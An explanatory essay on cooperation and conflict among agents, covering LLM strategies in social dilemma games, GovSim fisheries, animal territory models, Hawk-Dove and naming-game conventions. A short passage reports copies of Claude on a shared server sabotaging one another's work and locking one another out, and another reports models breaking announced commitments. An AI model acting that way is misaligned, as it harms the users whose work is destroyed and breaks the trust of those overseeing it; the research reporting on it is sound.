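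Most strategies depend on what the other players did in earlier rounds. In the public goods game, the collective strategy closest to Claude's average contributes in the first round, and afterwards whenever at least half of the others contributed in the previous round. Even when hardly anyone did, it contributes a quarter of the time. Its selfish counterpart from GPT does not contribute in the first round, and afterwards does so only if at least half of the others have contributed for two rounds in a row. If every member of a group runs this second program, none of them ever contributes.

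Willis and colleagues then mixed the collective and selfish strategies of a single model in all proportions, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, and let them play 20 rounds. No model was safest in every setting. In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when all members were selfish, largely because its selfish strategies often open with a contribution. The Claude and GPT groups collapsed once the share of collective strategies fell to around 40 per cent. In the common pool game, Gemini did well in groups of four, whatever the mixture, but in groups of 64 even its collective strategies achieved only half of the possible welfare, so a developer who had tested only small groups would have picked the model that fails in large ones.

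In the collective risk game, total payoff is highest when exactly half the agents contribute. Groups made up mostly of collective agents went on contributing beyond that point, which lowered their total payoff.

### When users copy whoever earns more

People who deploy agents can switch to whatever seems to work for others. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In every generation, the users' agents played four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then compared payoffs with one other user, picked at random, and either copied that user's model and attitude or kept their own. This is payoff-biased imitation. If π is a user's payoff on a scale from 0 to 1, user *i* copies user *j* with probability

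1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_j − π_i)))

where β sets the strength of selection. At β = 1, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time, one who is 0.2 ahead 55 per cent of the time, and one who is ahead by the maximum of 1 in 73 per cent of cases. The bias is slight, but it acts in each of 2,000 generations. The copier gets a fresh strategy from the same model and attitude, since users rarely know what program a peer's agent is running. Occasionally a model or attitude also changes at random.

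Willis and colleagues ran this with groups of 4 and of 64, a hundred times for each game. Welfare here runs from 0 for the worst total payoff possible in a game to 100 per cent for the best:

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

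The large groups' score of 23 per cent in the collective risk game is as bad as their other results, although it is the highest number. It means that the groups practically never averted the disaster. A group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores 24 per cent, because the worst outcome is to fall one contributor short, when many agents give up their unit for nothing. In the common pool game, 15 per cent means that a group harvested about 2.4 times the full stock over 20 rounds, when it could have harvested 10.5 times the full stock.

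The strength of selection, β, affects these figures, but groups of 64 still did far worse than groups of four in all three games when β was 0.25 or 4.

### Why small groups can protect cooperation

Willis and colleagues think group selection is the likely reason. A free-rider always earns more than the contributors in its own group, but contributors may still earn more on average across all groups. For example, if one group has three contributors and a free-rider, and another has four free-riders, each contributor gets 1.5 in the public goods game. The free-rider in their group gets 2.5, but the other four get 1 each, so free-riders average 1.3. Users who copy success would then copy the contributors more often.

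This works only if some groups by chance contain far more collective agents than others. When half of a large population is collective, on average one in 16 randomly formed groups of four consists entirely of collective agents. With groups of 64, this almost never happens, and all groups have a similar share of collective agents.

Chance grouping cannot be the whole explanation, though. In a group of four, an agent that contributes to the public good loses half a unit on balance, regardless of who else is in the group. Agents with fixed habits would therefore earn more by free-riding, averaged over all random groupings. Cooperation can earn more only if others respond to it, as most of the coded strategies do. In a group of four, an agent's choice can easily change another's next move because the other observes only three opponents, compared with 63 in a group of 64.

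Two checks by Willis and colleagues also count against explaining the results by lucky groups alone. Luck should even out when users play more games before they compare payoffs, but raising the number from 4 to 16 changed very little. In the common pool game with groups of four, stronger selection cut the share of collective users from 56 to 12 per cent, while welfare rose slightly, to 94 per cent. By then, 87 per cent of users had selfish Gemini agents, which preserve the stock well in small groups, so the stock was protected by how the agents played rather than by the attitude their users had asked for.

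### What these games leave out

The games are harsher than many real situations because each agent has only two choices. An agent cannot take just a little less, and a single round of intensive extraction by all agents destroys a full stock. The programs react to events within a game, but nobody can rewrite them mid-game when a situation arises that they do not cover.

The agents are also anonymous and cannot communicate. They know how many others cooperated in the last round but not which ones, so they cannot build reputations or punish particular members. In an experiment by Perolat and colleagues, agents trained by reinforcement learning kept others away from part of the stock, but the agents here cannot do that either. Willis and colleagues chose these conditions to represent assistants that belong to different people and share, for example, an online service that limits how many requests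 it will answer. The assumptions are reasonable in that case, but the results are probably too pessimistic where agents can recognise or talk to one another.

The experiment shows which instructions spread if users can see one another's payoffs and switch freely. It does not show that the models are selfish by default, because half of the strategies came from prompts that asked for selfishness. Real users may be loyal to a brand or care about more than payoff. The simulation also does not indicate how many months or years the change would take. The three models are small and inexpensive, and the researchers kept their reasoning effort low to save money.

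### GovSim, where agents can talk

The best-known experiment with communication is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and then talk. The remaining fish double in number, up to 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 per agent. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics. The instructions favour neither greed nor cooperation.

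Most of the 15 models tested did badly, and small ones such as Llama-3-8B never kept the resource going past the first month. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for all 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch outside the group, even the best picked a sustainable amount in at most about 30 per cent of cases. Talking partly made up for this weakness. Among the four most successful models, agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22 per cent more than those that could. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one.

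These agreements were fragile. After three months, Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit, and GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

All these models are now obsolete, and later work has revised the original conclusion that only the largest models can sustain the resource. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model. The same models passed and failed as in the original study, but the newer DeepSeek-V3 also lasted all 12 months. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025) found in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* that models trained to reason did better than general ones of similar size. In their *Reproducibility Study*, Silverio et al. (2026) tested a small reasoning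 model, with 14 billion parameters, and it sustained the resource.

Silverio et al. also explain one of GovSim's most quoted findings. Piatti and colleagues gave the agents a sentence based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?", and groups then survived four months longer on average. But the sentence also included the largest amount that each agent could safely take, and according to Silverio et al., the improvement came mainly from that number.

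In mixed groups, talking can curb overfishing if the fishery survives until the agents' first conversation. GPT-4o-mini on its own destroyed the fishery in the first month. With four DeepSeek-V3 agents, a single GPT-4o-mini agent overfished at first but cut its catch after the others objected, and all three runs lasted the full year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three lasted the year. With three, the fishery collapsed in the first month because the agents fish before they first talk.

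Curvo and colleagues also reversed the task by having agents clear rubbish from a shared house instead of catching fish. The mathematics stayed the same, but GPT-4o-mini and most of the other models that had failed in the fishery now lasted all 12 months. Some groups discussed taking turns, which never happened in the fishery. A GovSim score therefore depends partly on the story in the prompt and should be treated with caution as a measure of a model's general ability to share.

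Talk also helps less when agents have no reason to keep their word. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues assigned nine models public announcements of what they would do in one-round games, including a fishery and a public goods game, and then let them choose in private. The models departed from the announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. They had not written the announcements themselves, so they may not have treated them as commitments, and some departures helped the group. Still, the contrast with GovSim makes sense, because agents there see every catch and meet again the next month, while nobody can respond to a broken promise in a one-round game.

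### When there is barely enough

Newer models still deplete shared stocks, especially when supplies are tight. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight of them in a stricter fishery with five agents that could talk to each other. Each agent needed seven fish a round and dropped out permanently once its catch and savings could not cover this. When the lake could supply 50 fish a round and the group needed 35, all five survived all 12 rounds in 52.5 per cent of runs. The figure was 75 per cent when the agents could also write and vote on binding laws, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

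Rehm then ran versions in which the lake shrank. In one, the sustainable catch fell gradually to 32.5 fish, and the early surplus was just enough to cover the later shortage. Only 5 per cent of groups avoided starvation, with or without laws. When the sustainable catch fell to 28, almost none did. The agents often proposed removing members to reduce demand, but voted down nearly every law that named the members to be removed. When groups began with a reserve of 100 fish that they could share out, 27.5 per cent avoided starvation. These figures are a poor measure of progress since 2024, because the original GovSim agents could not starve.

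In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues looked for the point at which depletion begins. Four copies of a model ran households that could store electricity, switch off some appliances and draw on a shared reserve, which regrew fastest when half full. The researchers told each agent to protect its own supply and warned it that heavy use could reduce the reserve for everyone. The agents could not communicate. The researchers kept demand constant and varied only the speed of regrowth.

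GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the shared reserve as long as demand did not exceed its maximum regrowth rate. When demand was 10 per cent above that rate, the reserve fell below half full. When demand was 20 per cent above it, the reserve ran out within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. The agents themselves bore the consequences, because they had to draw electricity from the outside grid instead, over 90 per cent of it in the second half of the run.

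Scarcity did not make draining the reserve inevitable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely self-interested households would do under the same rules, depending on how much they cared about the future. If each round counted for 95 per cent as much as the one before it, the households preserved the reserve, because draining it would hurt their own later supply. At 90 per cent, they drained it much as the language models did. The calculation is approximate and assumes an endless game, and it does not show whether the models discounted the future heavily, misjudged the regrowth or failed to coordinate. More reasoning greatly reduced the shortfall for Gemini but made no significant difference for GPT or Grok.

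## How do territories form when no one draws the borders?

A fishing crew with a bay to itself has a good reason to leave some fish to breed, because nobody else will catch the offspring. The agents in the fishery experiments all drew on one shared stock, but many animals and some fishing communities divide up the resources they live on. A territory is an area that one agent or group uses and others stay out of. The others may avoid signs of a neighbour, give way to whoever came first, or be driven out.

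### Scent that neighbours avoid

A fox cannot guard its whole border, because it also has to feed. Instead it leaves scent marks, which go on working in its absence but fade after a time. Giuggioli, Potts and Harris (2011), in *Animal Interactions and the Emergence of Territoriality*, built a model out of little more than this, now known as the territorial random walk. The animals live on a grid and follow three rules:

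1. At each step, an animal moves to one of the four neighbouring squares at random.
2. It leaves scent on every square it visits. The scent stays active for a fixed number of steps, and another visit restarts the count.
3. An animal that comes upon another's active scent retreats to a neighbouring square without foreign scent, again at random.

*How do animal territories form and change?* (Potts and Lewis, 2014) describes a simpler version of the third rule, in which an animal cannot enter any square with foreign scent. An animal's territory at any moment is the set of squares that carry its active scent. The animals have no notion of a border and no attachment to any place.

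The example below uses a row of eight squares to show a border moving. Each scent mark lasts four steps. The numbers show how many steps each mark has left, and the stars show where animals A and B are.

```
square     1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8
step 0     A4*  A3   A2   A1   B4*  B3   B2   B1
step 1     A3   A4*  A1   .    B3   B4*  B1   .
step 2     A4*  A3   .    .    B4*  B3   .    .
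step 3     A3   A4*  .    B4*  B3   B2   .    .
```

At step 0, B is beside square 4 but cannot enter it, because A's scent there has one step left. A stays at the far end of its territory, the scent runs out, and B takes the square at step 3 without the two ever meeting. If scent lasted eight steps, the mark on square 4 would still have had three steps left when B tried to enter, and the border would have held.

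A border holds if the resident returns to its scent marks before they fade, which depends on how long the scent lasts compared with how long the animal takes to cross its territory and come back. In a sparse population, territories are larger and the journeys longer, so the same scent protects them less well. If scent never faded, the borders would never move. An animal whose scent faded immediately would hold only the square it occupied.

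Between these extremes the borders drift, but much more slowly than the animals move, because a territory can grow only where a neighbour gives ground. Potts and Lewis report that the results of many simulations fall on a single curve:

*K* = α*D* × e^(−β*D*ρ*T*)

Here *K* measures how fast a border drifts, *D* how fast a freely roaming animal spreads out, ρ the number of animals per unit of area, and *T* the lifetime of the scent. The constants α and β come from fitting the simulations. Because *T* is in the exponent, small changes in it have a large effect on *K*. If a given lifetime reduces *K* to a tenth of α*D*, doubling that lifetime reduces *K* to a hundredth of α*D*.

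Nobody has fully explained why the results fall on this curve. Potts and Lewis call it an unsolved issue, and Tao, Giunta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards transient space-use dynamics*, still describe the model's mathematics as not fully understood.

In a simulation with 16 animals, some home ranges (the areas that animals cover over a longer period) became much larger than others. Small ranges were squeezed between their neighbours, and hardly any animals visited the gaps between some of the ranges. Naturalists see all of this in the field. But the simulated animals were identical and the ground was uniform, so the differences came from the animals' starting positions and from chance. Uneven territories therefore don't prove that some animals are stronger or that some places have more food.

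Giuggioli and colleagues tested the model on red foxes in Bristol, where food was plentiful, with radio-tracking data on neighbouring foxes from three seasons between 1978 and 1991. They used the overlap between home ranges to infer how far the borders had drifted, and from that, how long the scent must last. They could check this estimate against observations from a mange outbreak in the 1990s, when neighbours took over a territory within three to four days after all its foxes died.

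A one-dimensional version of the model, which follows movement only along the line between two home ranges, gave a scent lifetime that agreed well with this delay. The two-dimensional version gave a lifetime that was too long, unless each fox also walked along part of the border and scented it on every visit. Foxes do investigate borders, so this assumption is reasonable, but it gives the model an extra number to adjust, which makes the agreement less impressive.

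If borders drift without limit, a territory can eventually end up anywhere. Someone who tracked the animals for long enough would see their ranges overlap completely and might wrongly conclude that they were not territorial. Many real animals, however, have stable home ranges. Potts, Harris and Giuggioli (2012), in *Territorial Dynamics and Stable Home Range Formation for Central Place Foragers*, reproduced these by adding a pull towards a den to their model. The borders still moved back and forth but no longer wandered off. With some settings, gaps opened between neighbouring ranges, like the buffer zones between wolf packs where deer find safety.

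Earlier models of wolf packs also contained dens. Giuggioli and colleagues had objected that fixing the dens in advance determines part of the outcome. The same objection applies to the 2012 model, which explains where the borders run once the dens are in place but not how the dens came to be spread out.

### Giving way to the owner

The simulated foxes turn back from foreign scent because they are programmed to. A real animal that wanted the land could ignore the scent and fight for it. The biologist John Maynard Smith used a game called Hawk-Dove to work out when an animal should fight.

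Two animals contest a territory worth 4 points to either. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and if injured it loses 6 points. A Dove only displays, and retreats if the other attacks. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 4 points or losing 6, which averages −1. Two Doves average 2 points each.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff to a Hawk** | −1 | 4 |
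| **Payoff to a Dove** | 0 | 2 |

A population of Doves does well until a Hawk turns up, because the Hawk gets 4 from every contest. A population of Hawks is no more stable, since a lone Dove gets 0 while the Hawks average −1. If a share *p* of the population are Hawks, the average payoffs are:

```
Hawk:  -1 x p + 4 x (1 - p)  =  4 - 5p
Dove:   0 x p + 2 x (1 - p)  =  2 - 2p
```

These are equal when *p* = 2/3. Both types then average 2/3, a third of what everyone would get in a population of all Doves. If Hawks become more common than this, they do worse than Doves and their share falls again.

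In 1973, Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the term "evolutionarily stable strategy" for this kind of stability. Once such a strategy is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Strategy *S* withstands an alternative *T* if *S* earns more against *S* than *T* does. If they tie, *S* must earn more against *T* than *T* earns against itself. This is stricter than a Nash equilibrium, where a tie is enough. Playing Hawk two-thirds of the time and Dove otherwise withstands both pure Hawk and pure Dove.

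Now suppose that the animals can tell which of them was there first. A new strategy becomes possible, which Maynard Smith called Bourgeois: fight like a Hawk if you are the owner, and behave like a Dove if you are the intruder. Each animal is the owner in half of its contests. In a population where nearly everyone follows this rule, the payoffs are:

| Strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average |
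|---|---|---|---|
| Fight if owner, yield if intruder | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always Hawk | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Always Dove | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose every owner fights for its territory and no intruder does. A Hawk, which always fights, does worse than the others because it keeps running into owners who fight back. A Dove, which never fights, also does worse because it shares its own territory with every intruder and never gains anyone else's. The ownership rule is therefore evolutionarily stable, and no one is injured as long as everyone follows it.

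The strategy of fighting as an owner and retreating as an intruder can also take over from the mixture of Hawks and Doves. While it is rare, it earns 2/3 like everyone else. But it earns 2 against its own kind, while the old mixture averages only 4/3 against it, so it has an advantage once it makes up even a small share of the population. Owners don't have to be stronger or value the land more. Both animals only have to recognise which of them is the owner, so that they agree on which will fight.

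The opposite rule works equally well in this model. If intruders fight and owners yield, every contest still has one animal that fights and one that yields, so the average is again 2, and an invading Hawk again gets 1.5. An animal with one rule averages only 0.5 against an animal with the other, because either both fight or both yield. Animals that follow the rule used by more than half the population therefore earn more. The table explains why animals would settle contests by ownership, but not why the owner should win.

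Maynard Smith answered that the table leaves out what happens after the contest. Under the reverse rule, the winner becomes an owner and must yield to the next intruder, and a territory that changes hands at every visit is worth less than 4. He mentioned one animal that may follow the reverse rule, the Mexican social spider *Oecobius civitas*. When one of these spiders is driven from its crevice, it may dart into another's, and the occupant then leaves to find a new one.

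Owners may also have a real advantage in fights, perhaps because they know the ground or because strong animals are more likely to have won a territory. Suppose an owner wins with probability *w*. Under the reverse rule, an owner that fought back would get 4*w* − 6(1 − *w*), which is better than yielding if *w* is above 0.6. A modest advantage for owners therefore makes the reverse rule unstable and the normal one more secure.

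If territory owners win because they are stronger, their victories are poor evidence that rivals respect ownership. The speckled wood butterfly illustrates this problem. In 1978 Nicholas Davies reported that males holding a patch of sunlight on the forest floor always beat intruders after a brief flight together. When two males both behaved as owners of the same patch, their contests lasted much longer. The study became a standard example of animals respecting ownership, but later experimenters suggested that owners win because the sun has warmed them up or because they were better fighters to begin with.

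Luck affects who ends up with land, even where strength decides most fights. *Energy, space and competition* (2026) models camelids, the family that includes camels and llamas. In the model, body size largely determined who won a confrontation, and smaller males lost most of theirs. But some males about as large as the successful ones also ended up without a territory, because they had been unlucky in a few confrontations. The borders were longer and more intricate when confrontations carried no penalty.

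A group whose members respect ownership can also spread out faster. *Accelerating Network-Agent Dispersion* (Zeng and Alpern, 2026) studies agents that wander around a network until every node has exactly one agent. For example, three agents might move around a ring of three nodes, where at each step each agent is equally likely to stay put, move left or move right. Each agent is equally likely to land on any node, so the chance that they occupy three different nodes is 6/27 at each step, and this takes 4.5 steps on average. If an agent that finds itself alone on a node keeps it, and any later arrival has to leave, the average falls to about 3.2 steps when all three start together.

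The benefit is much larger in big networks. With 100 agents starting at one node of a 100-node path, ownership combined with a shared preferred direction of movement cut the expected time by 99.22 per cent. A shared direction without ownership had little effect in most of the small networks. Like the foxes, the agents are programmed to follow the rule, so these figures measure how much ownership helps a group whose members already respect it.

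### Agents that learned to throw others out

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, gave their agents no rule about borders or ownership. Twelve agents, each learning separately by reinforcement learning, moved around a two-dimensional map and received a reward for every apple they collected. Each saw only the part of the map in front of it and a little to either side. An apple was more likely to grow back if others were still nearby:

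| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| More than 4 | 10% |

Once the agents had stripped a patch, it stayed bare until the game reset after 1,000 steps. Agents could also fire a beam that took any agent it hit out of the game for 25 steps. A hit did not directly change either agent's score, but both lost time for picking apples, the victim while it was out of the game and the shooter while it was chasing and aiming.

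A single agent on a small map learned to harvest it sustainably. Twelve agents on a large map went through three phases. For about the first 900 games, they were bad at picking apples, so apples stayed plentiful. They also learned not to use the beam, since it brought them no benefit. Then they became so good at finding apples that they stripped the whole map about halfway through each game. At the lowest point, they collected fewer than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

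The harvest began to recover after about 1,500 games. By then, agents had discovered that when apples were scarce, they could shoot a rival before it reached an apple they wanted. Later they shot one another even when apples were abundant. Because several agents were out of the game at any time, the rest took apples slowly enough for the stock to last. The total harvest ended slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the game. The recovery therefore depended on keeping some agents out of the game, and is weak evidence that any of them learned to hold back.

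Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents use the beam, to find out whether it would claim part of the map. That agent learned to stay in a small area and drive the others out of it. It collected more apples than they did and kept a healthy stock within its area, where any apple it left would later be its own. The other eleven could not exclude one another, and they generally exhausted the rest of the map. The pattern recurred when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points.

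One agent thus came to hold and conserve a territory, although it was rewarded only for apples. But the researchers had made it the only agent that could use force, and it did nothing to save the apples outside its territory. The experiment is good evidence of what an agent with that advantage learns to do, but it doesn't show whether equally powerful agents would divide the land between them.

In a further experiment, all twelve agents had the beam, and walls surrounded four regions of the map. Borders that were easier to defend led to greater inequality. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the rewards. Its lead faded as the others learned if the regions were equally rich, but they never caught up if apples grew faster in one region. With more entrances or no walls, learning first brought no advantage.

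Perolat and colleagues also estimated payoffs for groups with different numbers of agents using the beam, and found that the beam, which had relieved one social dilemma, created another. Late in training, an agent did better with a policy that used the beam, whatever the others did. The Nash equilibrium was for everyone to use it, although the group collected the most apples when seven agents did not use it.

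People playing a similar game in the laboratory have often divided the resource into territories, and some lobster fishers have done the same. Unlike these agents, however, they could bargain over the division.

In 2019, Joseph Suarez and colleagues introduced Neural MMO, a game world modelled on online games with many players, in which agents look for food and water and can attack one another. The researchers trained either one population or several, each with its own learned policy. A single population tended to explore along one route deep into the map, while eight populations spread out into different regions. The agents were not directly rewarded for spreading out. The populations may also have separated without defending any borders, because agents may simply have gone where rivals had left more food.

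In 2021, researchers at DeepMind released Melting Pot, a set of games for testing how trained agents cope with unfamiliar partners. In its Territory games, players claim pieces of wall, which later give rewards to whoever holds the claim. Players can also destroy the walls and knock one another out. In one version, each player starts in its own room, so there is an obvious way to divide the territory peacefully. A greedy player can break into the next room, but any wall it destroys permanently stops producing rewards, and the player leaves its own room unguarded. This version tests whether players will keep to borders that the designers suggested.

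### Borders that a language model wrote

A language model can describe a division of land directly, without millions of steps of trial and error. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write programs for an apple-picking game called Gathering. The map measured 38 by 16 squares and had about 120 apples. Each apple grew back after 25 steps regardless of how many others were left, so the ten agents could get in one another's way but not permanently deplete the apples.

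All ten agents ran the same program, which could read the whole map, including the other agents' positions. After each test, the language model was given its old program and the average reward, and had three chances to improve the program. In some runs it was also given the group's efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, four measures that Perolat and colleagues had introduced. The peace score falls when agents knock one another out.

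In a representative run with these extra measures, the program assigned every square to the agent that could reach it in the fewest steps, with ties going to the agent with the lower number. This is called a Voronoi partition. Each agent picked the apples in its own area, then waited where the next one would appear, and went elsewhere only if it had nothing left to do there. No agent fired a beam, and the borders shifted as the agents moved.

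A program written with only the average reward as a guide used a cruder division into ten vertical strips, each 3.8 columns wide. Its rules for shooting, chasing and running away also used up moves that could have been used to pick apples.

The extra measures made little difference to the harvest in this game. Gemini's programs collected an average of 4.59 apples per step with them and 4.58 without. There was little room for improvement, since 120 apples that each take 25 steps to return can yield at most about 4.8 per step. A simple program that sent each agent to the nearest apple collected 1.29 per step.

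The language model did design these borders, though. It wrote a program for every agent to run, so it could divide the territory without accounting for agents that followed other rules. The agents never disagreed about a border because each calculated the same map from the same information. Gallego leaves mixed populations, in which agents run different programs, to future work. Like an all-Dove population in the Hawk-Dove game, the peaceful program's agents do well among themselves but have no way to resist a Hawk, in this case an outsider that ignores their borders.

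Language-model agents that choose each move for themselves have rarely claimed land. *TerraLingua* (2026) simulated a world in which agents need food to survive, and used a separate language model to label the agents' behaviour from the logs. The labels showed few territorial claims in any version of the world. Claims were most frequent where food was abundant, at 0.055 per agent (about one for every 18 agents). One agent left a marker that began "This area is under my control" and threatened trespassers.

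Agents with plenty of food were the most territorial. The paper attributes this to abundance relieving the pressure to survive and encouraging agents to defend an area instead of cooperating. These agents could also remember more, but others with the same memory and scarce food made fewer claims, so memory alone cannot explain the difference. The even spread of the food might also matter. Territorial claims were rare and each version was run only five times, so the ranking could easily change.

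In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents running GPT-4.1-mini settled in patches of food once they had enough energy, while those running GPT-4o kept exploring. A patch where an agent settles is its territory only if other agents stay out.

### Claims on files and tasks

Software agents usually share files, machines and tasks rather than land. In a prototype that Anthropic describes on its engineering blog, several copies of Claude work on the same code. An agent claims a task by writing a text file to a shared folder and removes the file when it has finished. If two agents try to claim the same task, git, which synchronises their copies of the code, forces the second to choose another.

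Anthropic calls such a file a lock. It resembles a scent mark, because other agents find it and go elsewhere. But a lock doesn't fade, and git enforces it, so the arrangement doesn't depend on agents choosing to respect a claim.

Agents without such an arrangement can end up fighting over a shared machine. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes an experiment, published by Anthropic in August 2026, in which three copies of Claude with access to one server were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. According to Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), the agents concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work and lock one another out. In some cases, agents later apologised, removed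 their harmful code, arranged a truce and asked for a human to step in.

The agents could not have settled this "turf war" by drawing a border, because there was only one program and each agent had to convert all of it. Giving way to whichever agent started first would have stopped the fighting, if they had been able to tell which one that was, but the other two would have failed at their only task. In the Hawk-Dove game, by contrast, an animal that yields in one contest will be the owner in half of its others.

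## How do agents settle on shared conventions, and how few can overturn them?

A convention is a choice that agents keep making because the others make it, though another choice would have worked as well. Driving on the left is a convention, and so is the rule in the simple Hawk-Dove model that intruders give way to owners. An agent that breaks a convention while the others keep to it usually does worse. This explains why conventions last, but not how a population without a leader first adopts one.

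### The naming game

Researchers study this with the naming game, which goes back to work that Luc Steels published in 1995. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, adapted it for language-model agents. One game goes like this:

1. The program draws two agents at random from the population.
2. Each agent picks a word from a fixed list without seeing the other's pick.
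3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent stores both words and the result. Its memory holds only its last five games.

The program then draws another pair. No agent sees what the rest of the population is doing, and none is rewarded for agreement beyond its own pair.

An example with four agents and two words, Q and M, is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose each agent remembers three games and says the word its partners used most often in them. If the words tie, it copies its latest partner. The first choices are random.

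```
round    one pair          other pair
1        A: Q    B: M      C: M    D: M
2        A: M    C: M      B: Q    D: M
3        A: M    D: Q      B: M    C: M
4        all four agents say M
```

C and D happen to match in the first round. By the end of the third, A has heard M from B and C and Q only from D, so it stays with M. D has heard M, Q and M, so it gives up Q. If C and D had both started with Q, the same pairings would have led all four agents to Q.

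The outcome depends on agents remembering more than one game. If each agent copied its latest partner's word, a mismatched pair would swap words, and the population would always have three Ms and one Q.

### A bias that no single agent had

Ashery and colleagues ran the game with 24 agents and ten letters, using Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 (all with 70 billion parameters) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All agents in a population ran the same model. The prompt described a game against one partner, "Player 2", and didn't mention a population. Even so, whole populations settled on a single letter, within 15 rounds for every model except Llama 2. Llama 3 populations of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did populations that could choose from all 26 letters. These models are old, but later work has found similar behaviour in other models.

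Some letters won far more often than others, even though the rules treat them all alike. Sometimes the agents' initial preferences explained this. When given the whole alphabet, agents strongly preferred A from the start, and their populations settled on A.

More surprisingly, some populations favoured one convention even though individual agents had no preference. Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory picked M over Q in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with a fair coin, yet M won all 40 runs. M also won all 40 runs with Llama 3, whose agents had picked it slightly less than half the time, and 36 runs with Llama 2. The evidence for Claude is weak, because M won only 26 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

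Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to how the model responds to a mixed history. After one game, Llama 3.1 agents nearly always repeated their letter if it had matched and switched if it had not, so the two letters stayed equally common. In the third game, an agent that had said M to a partner's Q, and then Q to a partner's M, chose M in 84.8 per cent of cases. An agent that had said Q to a partner's M, and then M to a partner's Q, chose Q in 45.1 per cent. These figures would be equal if the model treated the letters alike.

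By the third game, agents overall chose M about 56 per cent of the time. Positive feedback then turned this majority into a convention, because the more agents said M, the more often M led to a match. The bias depends on what agents remember, so asking single agents for a first choice could not have revealed it.

### When the group overrides its members

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to words with social meaning and to much larger populations. It used eleven word pairs, such as "man" and "woman", and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B.

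With two words and a memory of five games, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose either word for each memory. A simulation could then look up these probabilities instead of running the model, which made populations of many thousands practical. In smaller populations, the results closely matched those from running the models directly.

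In populations of 24, interaction often amplified the agents' initial preferences. Individual Llama and GPT-4o agents leaned towards "Mexican" rather than "American", and their populations favoured it more strongly. Interaction could also create a preference. Agents that were individually neutral between "White" and "African" formed populations that favoured "African". In other cases interaction reversed a preference, so that populations tended to agree on "gay" although single agents preferred "straight". For Llama, this reversal occurred only in groups of six or more.

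Simpler versions of the naming game, in which each agent has a fixed bias, only amplify that bias. The direction of the bias also varied between models. Given a choice between "her" and "his", populations of QwQ and Phi agents settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although single agents of all four models started with almost the same preferences.

Flint and colleagues call these effects "collective misalignment", meaning that the group's choice departs from its members' initial preferences, not that it conflicts with human values. The agents saw the words without context and only had to pick the same one, so a population that settles on "gay" rather than "straight" is not expressing an opinion about gay or straight people.

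### Why large populations become predictable

The bias grew with the size of the population. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won this share of the runs:

| Agents | Runs won by "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Above a critical size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. This size ranged from two agents (Llama with "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (QwQ with "Black" and "White").

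In a small group, luck in the first few games can decide the outcome. If *N* agents each choose their first word by flipping a fair coin, the share that picks a given word typically differs from one half by 0.5/√*N*, which is about 10 percentage points for 24 agents and half a point for 10,000. The model's own tendencies do not shrink as the population grows, so they outweigh luck in a large population.

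Flint and colleagues made this exact with mean-field theory, which predicts a large group by letting each agent respond to the average state of the others. Let *x_k* be the share of agents whose memory is *k*. It changes at the rate

d*x_k*/d*t* = −*x_k* + Σ_i Σ_j *x_i* *x_j* *P_k*(*i*, *j*)

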